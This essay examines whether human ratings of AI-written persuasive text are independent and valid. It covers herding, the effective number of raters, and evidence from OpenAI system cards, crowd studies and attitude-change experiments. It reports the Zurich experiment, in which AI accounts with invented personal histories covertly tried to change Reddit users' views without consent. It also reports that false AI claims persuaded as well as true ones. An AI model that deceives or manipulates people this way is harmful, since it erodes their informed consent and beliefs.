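# How reliable are human ratings of persuasive AI output when raters influence one another?

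## What is being rated, and what makes ratings independent?

Language models produce arguments, campaign messages and conversations that aim to change people's minds. Researchers and developers often assess how convincing this output is by asking people, called raters, to judge it. Some studies use a panel, a small group chosen by the organisers. Others use a crowd, which is large and either open to anyone or hired through an online platform. The organisers then combine the ratings into one verdict, usually an average or a majority, on the assumption that many judgements are more reliable than one. How much more reliable they are depends on whether the raters make different mistakes or the same ones.

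Suppose a hundred people, each working alone, score an AI-written argument for a tax on sugary drinks from 1 (not at all convincing) to 5 (very convincing). Their scores range from 1 to 5 and average 3.2. Another hundred people from the same population then score the same argument on a page that shows the running average of all scores so far. This time most scores fall between 3 and 5, and the average is 3.9. The second set of scores may well be worse, even though the raters' closer agreement makes it look more trustworthy.

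A person's latent rating is the score they would have given without seeing anyone else's. Social influence is a change in a judgement that comes from knowing how others judged or reacted. Herding occurs when this influence draws later raters towards the verdicts of earlier ones.

### Three things a study may record

The 1-to-5 score measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing a rater says a message is. One question is enough to collect it, but a rater can give a message a 5 without changing their view of taxes on drinks.

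In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two items and picks the more persuasive one. Raters don't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, but their choice shows only which item ranked higher, even if both are weak. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) recovers some of the lost detail. Three annotators compared each of 2,697 pairs of texts, chose the one with the more persuasive language, and rated it marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. The wording of the task also matters a good deal. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), raters compared messages for warmth and for practicality, and were told to judge the language and ignore how the text affected them personally. Such ratings describe a message's style but give little evidence of whether it would persuade anyone.

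Attitude change is how far a message moves people's own stated position, compared either with a control group or with their own earlier answer. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), participants marked their agreement with a controversial statement on a slider with six positions from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that argued against their view, and marked the slider again. Someone who moves from 20 to 40, toward the AI's position, has changed by 20 points, and no one has to judge whether the AI was persuasive.

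*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that perceived persuasiveness can overstate real persuasion. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight methods, of which four score belief change, two score the argument itself and two score behaviour. The choice of measure also affects where social influence can enter. For example, raters who see a running average of others' scores for a message about a tax may rate the message higher without changing their opinion of the tax.

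### Evidence and the wish to fit in

Knowing other people's ratings can change a rater's score for two reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence leads a person to accept what others report as evidence about reality. For example, a rater might see an average of 4.1, wonder whether they missed something and reread the argument. Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect. A panel member might think the argument deserves a 2 but say 4 after three colleagues do, to avoid seeming difficult.

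Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction on 101 psychology students, using a task unrelated to persuasion. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a given line in length, an easy judgement, after hearing or seeing other people's answers. The experimenters arranged for those answers to be unanimous and wrong on 12 of every 18 trials. Over two series of trials, students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction. The average was 5.92 when partitions separated the students and lights on a panel showed the others' supposed answers. It more than doubled, to 12.47, when the experimenters kept the partitions but told the students that they formed a group and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets.

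In earlier work by Solomon Asch, people who did such a task alone made fewer than one error on average. Anonymity therefore removed only a small part of the effect, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed what remained largely to informational influence. The experiment did not fully separate informational from normative influence, however, because many students behind the partitions did not realise that their answers were anonymous. The result for students in the anonymous condition who first wrote down their own judgement also bears on latent ratings. They made only 1.37 errors on average, so they could evidently see the right answer, and most of them kept to it once they had written it down.

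Persuasiveness can't be checked the way the length of a line can. Students made somewhat more errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.60 per series against 2.20), which fits Deutsch and Gerard's view that unsure people rely more on others. By that reasoning, people rating persuasiveness should rely on others even more. But Deutsch and Gerard also expected people to discount the judgments of others who seem equally unsure, and they had no data on this. Estimating the size of the effect for AI-written arguments therefore requires experiments on more similar material.

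Anonymity weakens normative influence but does little to reduce informational influence, because an anonymous rater can still treat the average as evidence. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes the usual outcome of informational influence as private acceptance, a real change of opinion. A rater who has changed their mind this way will repeat the new score in a private interview, so asking raters afterwards whether they meant their scores will not recover the latent rating.

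### Independence, agreement and validity

A rater's error can only be defined relative to a target. For perceived persuasiveness, a sensible target is the average latent rating in the population that the study is about, and the error is the difference between one person's score and that average. Ratings are independent when their errors are uncorrelated after accounting for the content. Content has to be accounted for because if a hundred people score fifty arguments, their scores will rise and fall together when some arguments are better than others, and the study is trying to measure this shared variation. *Investigating Judge Local Independence*, a note on Rasch models (a family of statistical models for tests and ratings), states the same requirement, that the residuals should be independent of one another after the model has explained the systematic differences.

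It helps to write each score as a sum:

score = content + shared error + own error

Averaging over many raters reduces their individual errors, because one person's harshness offsets another's generosity, but it does not reduce the error they share.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely raters' scores match, whatever the reason. Krippendorff's alpha measures it by comparing the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between items rather than between people scoring the same item. Values of alpha for persuasiveness differ widely. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who picked the more persuasive of two arguments agreed on 56 per cent of pairs, with an alpha of 0.118. The annotators of persuasive language in *Measuring and Benchmarking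 Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* reached 0.61. The two studies used different materials and asked different questions, and people may find it easier to agree on which text tries harder to persuade than on which one succeeds.

Neither alpha nor the intraclass correlation distinguishes agreement about content from shared error. If every rater overrates the same glib argument, their scores match and both statistics rise. Herding inherently has this effect, and it also makes the average rating less precise. If the latent ratings in the sugar-tax case have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the average from a hundred people who score alone has a standard error of 0.10. If everyone after the first person instead enters the midpoint between their latent rating and the running average on the screen, the spread of the scores falls to about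 half a point, so agreement improves. But the standard error of the final average rises to about 0.15, the same as for some 42 people scoring alone. An analyst who calculated the standard error from the observed spread and assumed independence would report about 0.05, a third of the true figure.

The raters in this example are reasonable to use the running average, since it carries real information and brings most of their scores closer to the target than their latent ratings would have been. But this makes the final average less accurate, because early errors enter the running average, influence later scores, and so count repeatedly. The first person's error has a weight of about 11 per cent in the final average, compared with 1 per cent if all the raters' errors counted equally.

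Ratings are valid if they measure what the study claims to measure. Raters can judge independently and agree closely but still be rating something else, such as good grammar. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy where the truth is known. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined experts' forecasts of quantities whose true values later became available, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

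Raters with low independence can still be highly accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied model judges, which are language models that do the work of human raters. The judges picked the better of two AI responses, and each pair had a trusted answer. Three leading models from different companies shared so many errors that they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time. Five smaller models, whose errors overlapped less, were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges but were right only 71 per cent of the time.

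### The effective number of raters

The figures of 1.4 and 2.8 come from a formula that applies to people as well. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would give an average as precise as the correlated ratings in hand. Let n raters have errors of equal variance, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average is the variance of a single rating multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For independent raters r is zero and the multiplier is simply 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

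effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 raters and r = 0.1, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9, so the average is only as precise as one from about 9 independent raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average is 0.33 points, compared with 0.10 if the raters were independent. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds that limit, which is 10 when r = 0.1.

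| Number of raters | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Work on model judges has since taken up this result. For example, *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the 1/r ceiling to argue for panels of only three judges.

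A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for human raters and large enough to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used tests of everyday inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, in which 100 annotators had labelled each item. He estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. His method draws labels at random from the pooled answers to each item, so it detects errors that the whole crowd tends to make but misses those shared only by a cluster of like-minded raters. Inference items also have a more or less correct answer. The exact figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for persuasiveness, but they give little reason to assume that r is zero.

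The formula describes the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also requires a value for r. A study cannot estimate r from a hundred scores of a single argument, because a shared error shifts all the scores equally without changing their spread. To estimate r, the study needs many items and an outside reference for each, such as latent ratings from a separate group.

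Raters' errors become correlated in two ways. Raters can influence one another through contact, as when they talk, hear applause, or see a running average. They can also respond to shared cues, which are features of the material or setting that push many raters the same way even without contact. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a 2009 paper on expert advice by Broomell and Budescu, lists both but gives most of its attention to shared information and similar training. In one of its examples, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast the magazine's yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, though part of that must reflect what they all got right.

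Model judges show the second route more clearly, since they can answer without seeing one another's verdicts. The nine judges Kohli tested came from seven model families, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Similarly, hiding the running average in the sugar-tax case would close only the route through contact. The hundred people who score alone still read the same fluent prose, perhaps under the same authorship label (a statement that an AI or a person wrote the text), and any error those cues produce will also be in their average of 3.2.

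## Are the raters in tests of AI persuasion independent of one another?

Raters probably judged alone in most of the tests described here, but the researchers seldom say so. They also tend to leave out other details needed to check independence, such as who the raters were and how many items each person judged.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report that accompanied the o1 language model, describes two tests with human raters. The better known uses posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite counterarguments. For *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), Breum, Egdal and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare AI-written arguments about climate change. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Singh, Singla and colleagues, introduces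 a benchmark called PersuasionBench, part of which uses people's likes and dislikes of AI-written social media captions. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract by a team at the University of Zurich, reports an experiment in which AI-powered accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView. A reply succeeded if it earned a "delta", which forum users award to a comment that has changed their view.

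| Test | Who rated | Verdict | Could raters see others' verdicts? | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, forum replies | "Human evaluators", no further description | Score from 1 to 5 | Not stated | Not stated (3,000 evaluations in total) | Not stated |
| OpenAI, political messages | "Human subjects", no further description | More persuasive of two | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
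| Breum and colleagues | Experienced Mechanical Turk workers | More convincing of two | Not stated | 10 | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Singh and colleagues, captions | Users of a company's caption tool | Like or dislike | Captions appeared separately; no mention of others' votes | 1, the user who requested the caption | None possible with one rater |
| Zurich experiment | The author of each forum post | Delta or no delta | Other replies, yes; vote counts not stated | 1 | None possible with one rater |

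### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI collected posts from the forum, such as one arguing that guests should take off their shoes by default, along with persuasive replies that people had written. It also prompted its models to reply to posts. Each evaluator read a post with a human or AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a custom rubric.

OpenAI used these scores to calculate a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. Leaving ties aside, a model exactly as persuasive as the people in the baseline would be at the 50th percentile. In December 2024 OpenAI placed o1, o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) gave the same range for o3-mini a month later, based on ratings of a near-final version. OpenAI treated scores above the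 95th percentile as clearly superhuman, and it rated the persuasion risk of both o1 and o3-mini as medium. These models are now old, and the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The percentile depends heavily on the human baseline. OpenAI calls the human replies persuasive but does not explain how it chose them. If it chose only replies that had changed someone's mind, a model at the 85th percentile would rank higher among ordinary replies. The percentile also does not measure the size of the lead. If every model reply scored 4 and every human reply scored 3, the model would reach the 100th percentile with a lead of one point.

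For the same reason, an error that raters share can shift the percentile a long way. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and model replies deserve one point more than human replies on average. The correct percentile is then 76. If raters all give half a point too much to well-organised prose, and only the models write that way, the percentile rises to 86.

The total of 3,000 evaluations is also a poor guide to precision, because OpenAI does not report how many people made them. If 100 people made 30 evaluations each, and any two errors by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of raters would give 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 770 independent evaluations. If each person scored both human and AI replies, errors such as general harshness would reduce precision less, because harshness would lower both scores, but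 a personal liking for the way models write would not cancel out.

In OpenAI's second test, a pairwise comparison, people read two short political messages from different models and chose the one they would find more persuasive on social media. o1 won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o in the December 2024 report and 53.3 per cent in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it compares new models with the latest version of models already in use, so GPT-4o may have changed in between. But without the number of raters or a margin of error, readers can't tell whether the reversal came from a change in the models, a change in the raters or chance.

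The o3-mini report describes its raters in more detail in its section on safety. Testers looked for prompts that would produce unsafe answers, and three groups then judged which model had answered more safely. The testers who had written the prompts rated o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 73.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 83.1 per cent for other testers and 82.4 per cent for an outside labelling company. Judging safety is a different task from judging persuasiveness, but a gap of about ten points is a good reason to report who the raters were.

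OpenAI's own rules have not required it to test persuasion since 15 April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate models' persuasive capabilities. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

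OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the revised framework, contains no persuasion test. OpenAI still says in the framework that it studies the persuasive capabilities of its models, so it may run the ChangeMyView test internally, though it would not have to publish the result.

### Pairs of arguments on Mechanical Turk

Breum and colleagues describe their procedure much more fully. They had one copy of the language model Llama 2 try to convince another copy, which played a climate-change sceptic. The arguments came in different styles, such as offering factual knowledge, expressing trust or giving emotional support. The researchers then paired arguments that had changed the simulated sceptic's answer. Ten human workers saw each pair side by side, in random order, and picked the more convincing argument.

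Only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95 per cent acceptance rate could take part. The researchers displayed the arguments as images, which made it harder for workers to hand the job to text-processing software. They also planted extra pairs, equal to 10 per cent of the total, in which one argument was plainly weak or invalid. They discarded the work of anyone who failed more than a quarter of these checks or had not seen one. After they excluded 16 people, 2,016 judgements remained.

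These checks catch careless raters and bots, but they do not test independence, because a worker who copied someone else's sensible choices would pass them. Mechanical Turk workers normally complete tasks on their own screens, so copying was unlikely, although Breum and colleagues do not say what the workers could see. Repeated judgements by the same people are a more likely source of shared error. Every worker had to judge at least ten pairs, so at most about 200 people made the 2,016 judgements.

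Agreement among the workers was fairly high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. If workers chose the left and right arguments equally often, two workers judging the same pair agreed about 76 per cent of the time. On the similar task in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, agreement was barely above chance. The Mechanical Turk workers may have agreed more because they had passed strict screening, or because the arguments they compared differed clearly in style.

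Breum and colleagues then ranked the styles using a Bradley-Terry model, which converts pairwise choices into a strength score for each style. If two styles have strengths p and q, the model estimates that the first beats the second with probability p / (p + q). To ensure high-quality judgements, the researchers used only pairs on which at least 80 per cent of the workers agreed for their main results, but this filter can also distort the result.

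If 60 per cent of all potential raters would prefer argument A to argument B, the chance that eight or more of ten independent raters will agree is only 18 per cent, so the filter would remove most such pairs. In the pairs that remain, A receives 79 per cent of the votes on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those pairs would therefore put A's strength at 3.7 times B's, when the correct ratio is 1.5. If raters chose by coin toss, 11 per cent of pairs would still pass the filter and look like strong agreement.

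The filter also removes pairs on which people really differ. If facts persuade half the population and emotional support persuades the other half, raters will split on a comparison between the two styles and the filter will remove the comparison, although the split is a finding about persuasion. But pairs on which raters make the same mistake are especially likely to stay in. If workers tended to prefer the longer argument, the filter would favour pairs with a large difference in length.

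Breum and colleagues checked how much the filter affected their ranking by varying the agreement threshold from 50 to 90 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold includes every pair, because at least half the raters always agree when there are only two options. As the threshold rose, arguments written without any style instruction fell in the ranking and those expressing trust moved up, but the order otherwise hardly changed. Their finding that people favoured arguments rich in factual knowledge therefore does not depend on the filter. The size of that preference is less certain, because the published strengths come from the pairs that passed the filter.

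### Likes for captions and tweets

For PersuasionBench, Singh and colleagues worked with a large company that had released a caption-writing tool to more than 20,000 of its users. A user entered an idea for a social media post, received an AI-written caption and could like or dislike it, then give a reason and leave a comment. Each caption appeared on its own, and Singh and colleagues do not mention showing users other people's votes, so users had little opportunity to influence one another.

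Each caption has only one rater, the person who asked for it, so no one can separate the caption's quality from that user's taste or calculate agreement between raters. Each user could generate up to 50 captions, so a few enthusiastic or irritable people might account for many of the votes. A like is also weak evidence of persuasion, since it may only mean that the user was happy with the draft.

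Most of PersuasionBench treats likes on tweets as votes. Singh and colleagues assembled about 1.57 million pairs of tweets. The tweets in each pair had similar content, came from the same company account within 45 days of each other, and differed substantially in likes. The benchmark counts the tweet with more likes as the more persuasive. Matching tweets in this way removes many differences between them, such as account popularity.

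The likes are not independent of one another, because Twitter shows the number of likes to everyone who sees a tweet. Likes and reposts also affect how many people see it. If one of two equally good tweets happens to get attention in its first hour, it may end the day with far more likes, and the benchmark will score its wording as better. Most of these tweets were marketing by companies, so even a real difference in appeal might not carry over to political or moral arguments.

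### Verdicts given in public

Some tests take place in public, where raters can hear one another react. In February 2019 IBM's Project Debater, an AI system that argues aloud, debated the champion debater Harish Natarajan before a live audience in San Francisco. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools. Support for subsidies fell from 79 per cent before the debate to 62 per cent after it, while opposition rose from 13 to 30 per cent, so Natarajan won. Audience members voted on their own position, so the result measures attitude change, but there was no control group. They had also heard one another laugh and applaud during the hour-long debate. It is therefore impossible to tell from the votes how far people responded to the speakers and how far they responded to one another.

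The Zurich experiment used a less visible audience. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView. For each post, the system generated 16 draft replies, and a model judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The team assigned posts at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. Their replies earned a delta in 17 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 23).
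- In the personalised condition, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the person's earlier posts. The rate was 18 per cent (13 to 25).
- In the community-aligned condition, a model trained on past comments that had won deltas wrote the replies. The rate was 9 per cent (5 to 14).

*Can AI Change Your View?* compares the AI's figure with a baseline of 3 per cent for human comments and presents the difference as a three- to sixfold advantage for AI. But the AI's figure is for the best of 16 drafts, as chosen by a model judge, whereas the baseline includes every direct reply to a post, even hasty ones.

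The results are also uncertain because the team dropped every post that was later deleted, leaving 478, or 45 per cent of the original total. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and deletions were spread evenly, the three rates would fall to roughly 8, 8 and 4 per cent. All three would still be above the human baseline of 3 per cent, but a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts in that baseline the same way.

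A delta is a stronger sign of persuasion than a score from 1 to 5 because it comes from the poster, whose view the comments were meant to change. But other users can influence the poster's decision. Before responding to a comment, the poster may have read several rival replies, seen other users support or attack the comment, and awarded deltas elsewhere in the thread. For human comments, the team counted a delta that appeared anywhere in the discussion below the comment, so a comment could earn credit for a point that another user added later.

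Votes may also have influenced which comments received deltas. The AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so other users approved of many of their comments. The abstract does not specify which vote totals a poster could see before awarding a delta. Reddit lets forums temporarily hide the scores of new comments, but votes can still affect a comment's position on the page, so a poster might notice a popular comment first and take it more seriously. Normative influence is also possible, since the forum is for people open to changing their minds, and a poster who never awards a delta may look stubborn.

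The posts mostly had different authors, and one author's delta would rarely affect another's, unlike a running average that pulls a hundred raters towards the same score. The dependence is within each thread, between the poster's verdict and everyone else's reactions. It would bias the comparison if AI comments attracted more visible approval than equally persuasive human comments, for example by appearing earlier. The team reports that its results held after it controlled for how soon each comment followed the post, which makes timing a less likely explanation. It does not report a similar check for votes or supporting replies.

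Whether this influence counts as an error depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. An estimate of how often AI accounts would change minds on Reddit should include the effect of other users' approval, because any real campaign would benefit from it. A test of whether a model writes more persuasive text than people do needs to exclude that effect, which can't be separated from the delta rates.

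Other researchers are unlikely to repeat the experiment in the same form. The university's ethics committee had approved it, and a researcher read each comment before it was posted, but the forum's users did not know they were taking part. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected to the lack of consent and to AI accounts with invented personal histories. The university then said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. The extended abstract, written while the experiment was running, gives only overall delta rates, not the replies and votes that each poster had seen.

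## Do ratings of persuasiveness show what actually persuades?

Even if every rater in these tests had judged alone, most of the scores would still have measured perceived persuasiveness, and a message that people call convincing may change few minds. Researchers who study health and political campaigns have argued for years over whether such ratings reflect actual persuasion, because campaigns often choose between drafts by asking people which one seems more persuasive. Most of their evidence concerns messages written by people, but the same problem arises with AI-written messages, since a developer who compares two models by their ratings also assumes that the higher-rated one changes more minds.

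### Comparing people and comparing messages

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 correlations between how effective people found a message and their attitude towards what it recommended. The average correlation was 0.41 after correcting for measurement error, which weakens observed correlations. Dillard and colleagues concluded that such ratings are useful for developing campaigns.

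O'Keefe's 2018 review of 151 message pairs suggests that ratings of persuasiveness do not reliably show which message persuades more. For each pair, he checked whether the message with the higher average rating also had the larger effect on outcomes such as attitudes, intentions or behaviour. It did in 58 per cent of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance.

Both results can be true, because the correlation of 0.41 is a comparison between people and the hit rate of 58 per cent is a comparison between messages. Suppose eight people with similar views are split at random between two arguments for a tax on sugary drinks. Each person rates the argument they read and then says how much they support the tax.

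| | Ratings out of 10 | Support afterwards, 0 to 100 | Average rating | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 35, 55, 75, 95 | 7 | 65 |
| Argument B | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 6 | 70 |

Across the eight people, the correlation between ratings and support is 0.95. But argument A has the higher average rating, while readers of argument B end up supporting the tax more, so a campaign that trusted the ratings would choose the less persuasive argument.

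This can easily happen when ratings depend on people's existing views. Someone who already favours the tax will tend to call an argument for it convincing, and will support the tax afterwards even if the argument had no effect. Similarly, smokers who have already tried to quit tend to rate anti-smoking adverts higher than other smokers do. In his 2018 review, O'Keefe treated a strong correlation across people as a sign that ratings could identify the better message, but he later rejected that reasoning.

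Supporters of ratings have also looked at cause and effect. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed responses to fear appeals, messages that warn of a danger. In its first two data sets, with about 200 people each, a model in which perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion fitted better than the reverse. Both data sets were cross-sectional, however, so the causal order is inferred from a statistical model. And even if finding a message convincing helps to change a person's mind, messages can work in other ways, for example by supplying a fact that readers remember after forgetting the clumsy prose around it.

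A hit rate of 58 per cent is consistent with raters having some skill. If the pairs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 66 per cent. Experiments also measure each message's effect with error, so researchers will sometimes misidentify the better message when two work almost equally well. If researchers and raters each identified the better message in 70 per cent of pairs, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree in 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But O'Keefe also correlated the messages' ranks on rated and actual persuasiveness within each of 35 studies, and the average correlation was −0.05, whereas even modest skill should have produced a positive one.

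Pretest ratings of persuasiveness can mislead. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants in two pretests rated several COVID-19 messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested how four messages affected people's intentions to follow health guidance. All four worked better than no message, but across three studies none consistently worked better than a standard public health message.

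### Can professionals predict which messages work?

Asking someone how convincing they find a message differs from asking them to predict its effect on others. A rater who dislikes an advert might still expect it to work. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals are good at such predictions.

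The researchers collected 172 written messages about 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) lists voter guides and politicians' social media accounts among the sources. The researchers then randomly assigned 23,167 people either to see messages on three issues or to see none, and asked everyone for their opinions. They estimated each message's effect by comparing the two groups.

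Next, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions about these effects, and 21,247 lay people made 63,442. Both groups did barely better than chance. Lay people overestimated the messages' effects, but after Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

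A group can predict well even when its members predict poorly. If 1,000 people each had a 52 per cent chance of picking the better of two messages, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. O'Keefe's review is therefore the more worrying result for panels and crowds, because it compares messages by their average ratings. Averaging had already removed much of the individual error, yet the higher-rated message was the more effective one only slightly more than half the time. Shared errors and noise in the experiments are both likely reasons.

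Some forecasters have done better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and lay people predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats in the United States. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people, but all three groups overestimated the effects. This shows that forecasting skill is possible, but it doesn't show that the skill is common, because seven messages on one subject are a much narrower test than 172 messages on 21 issues.

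Political advertising gives further reason to doubt that ratings show what persuades. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The adverts differed somewhat in their effects, but common theories of what makes advertising persuasive poorly predicted which would do best.

None of these studies tested whether raters can pick the more persuasive of two AI-written texts. They do show that researchers need to check this before treating ratings as a measure of persuasion. OpenAI, for example, based its percentile scores entirely on ratings of perceived persuasiveness.

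### Measuring attitude change

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* measured people's attitudes to policies instead of their opinions of the messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues took the same approach in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a much larger study first released in June 2026. It consists of four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

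In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions about a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and answered the questions again. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, to account for any change caused by answering twice or by having a conversation. The persuader's effect is the difference in average agreement after the chat between the persuader's group and the control group, adjusted for participants' earlier answers.

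Participants averaged nearly three conversations each, and most persuaders held several, so the results from different conversations are not fully independent. Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for this in their statistical model by including each participant's and each persuader's general tendency towards higher or lower scores.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
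|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament for online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

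The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without that limit, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it could supply in the time available.

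Participants also rated their conversation partner, so their ratings can be compared with how much their attitudes changed. The unrestricted AI scored about 12 points higher than the restricted one for the strength of its arguments, and it changed attitudes by 4.2 points more. The more persuasive version therefore also received the higher rating. However, the two versions were easy to tell apart because one made three times as many claims as the other. Two drafts of a message usually differ much less.

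The ratings were a poor guide to more specific qualities. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with attitude change as true ones, so a persuader can score as well on a test of attitude change by misleading people as by informing them.

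### Real money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm knew the cause well, having raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Donating just to please the researchers would have cost participants money, although only a few pence. The canvassers had to work through a text chat, so the result does not show how they would have done in person.

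Participants in this experiment rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. These included questions about emotional appeals, even though the researchers had told the AI to focus on what donations achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, persuasion raised the ratings, whereas the study of fear appeals favoured the opposite causal order.

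Most studies can't measure behaviour, so they measure attitudes instead. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* supports this practice. Across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. AI conversations may be an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action.

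### Why an earlier review found no AI advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The pooled estimate was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30 points, the top of that interval is an AI lead of about 3 points. That is smaller than any of AI's leads in the table above.

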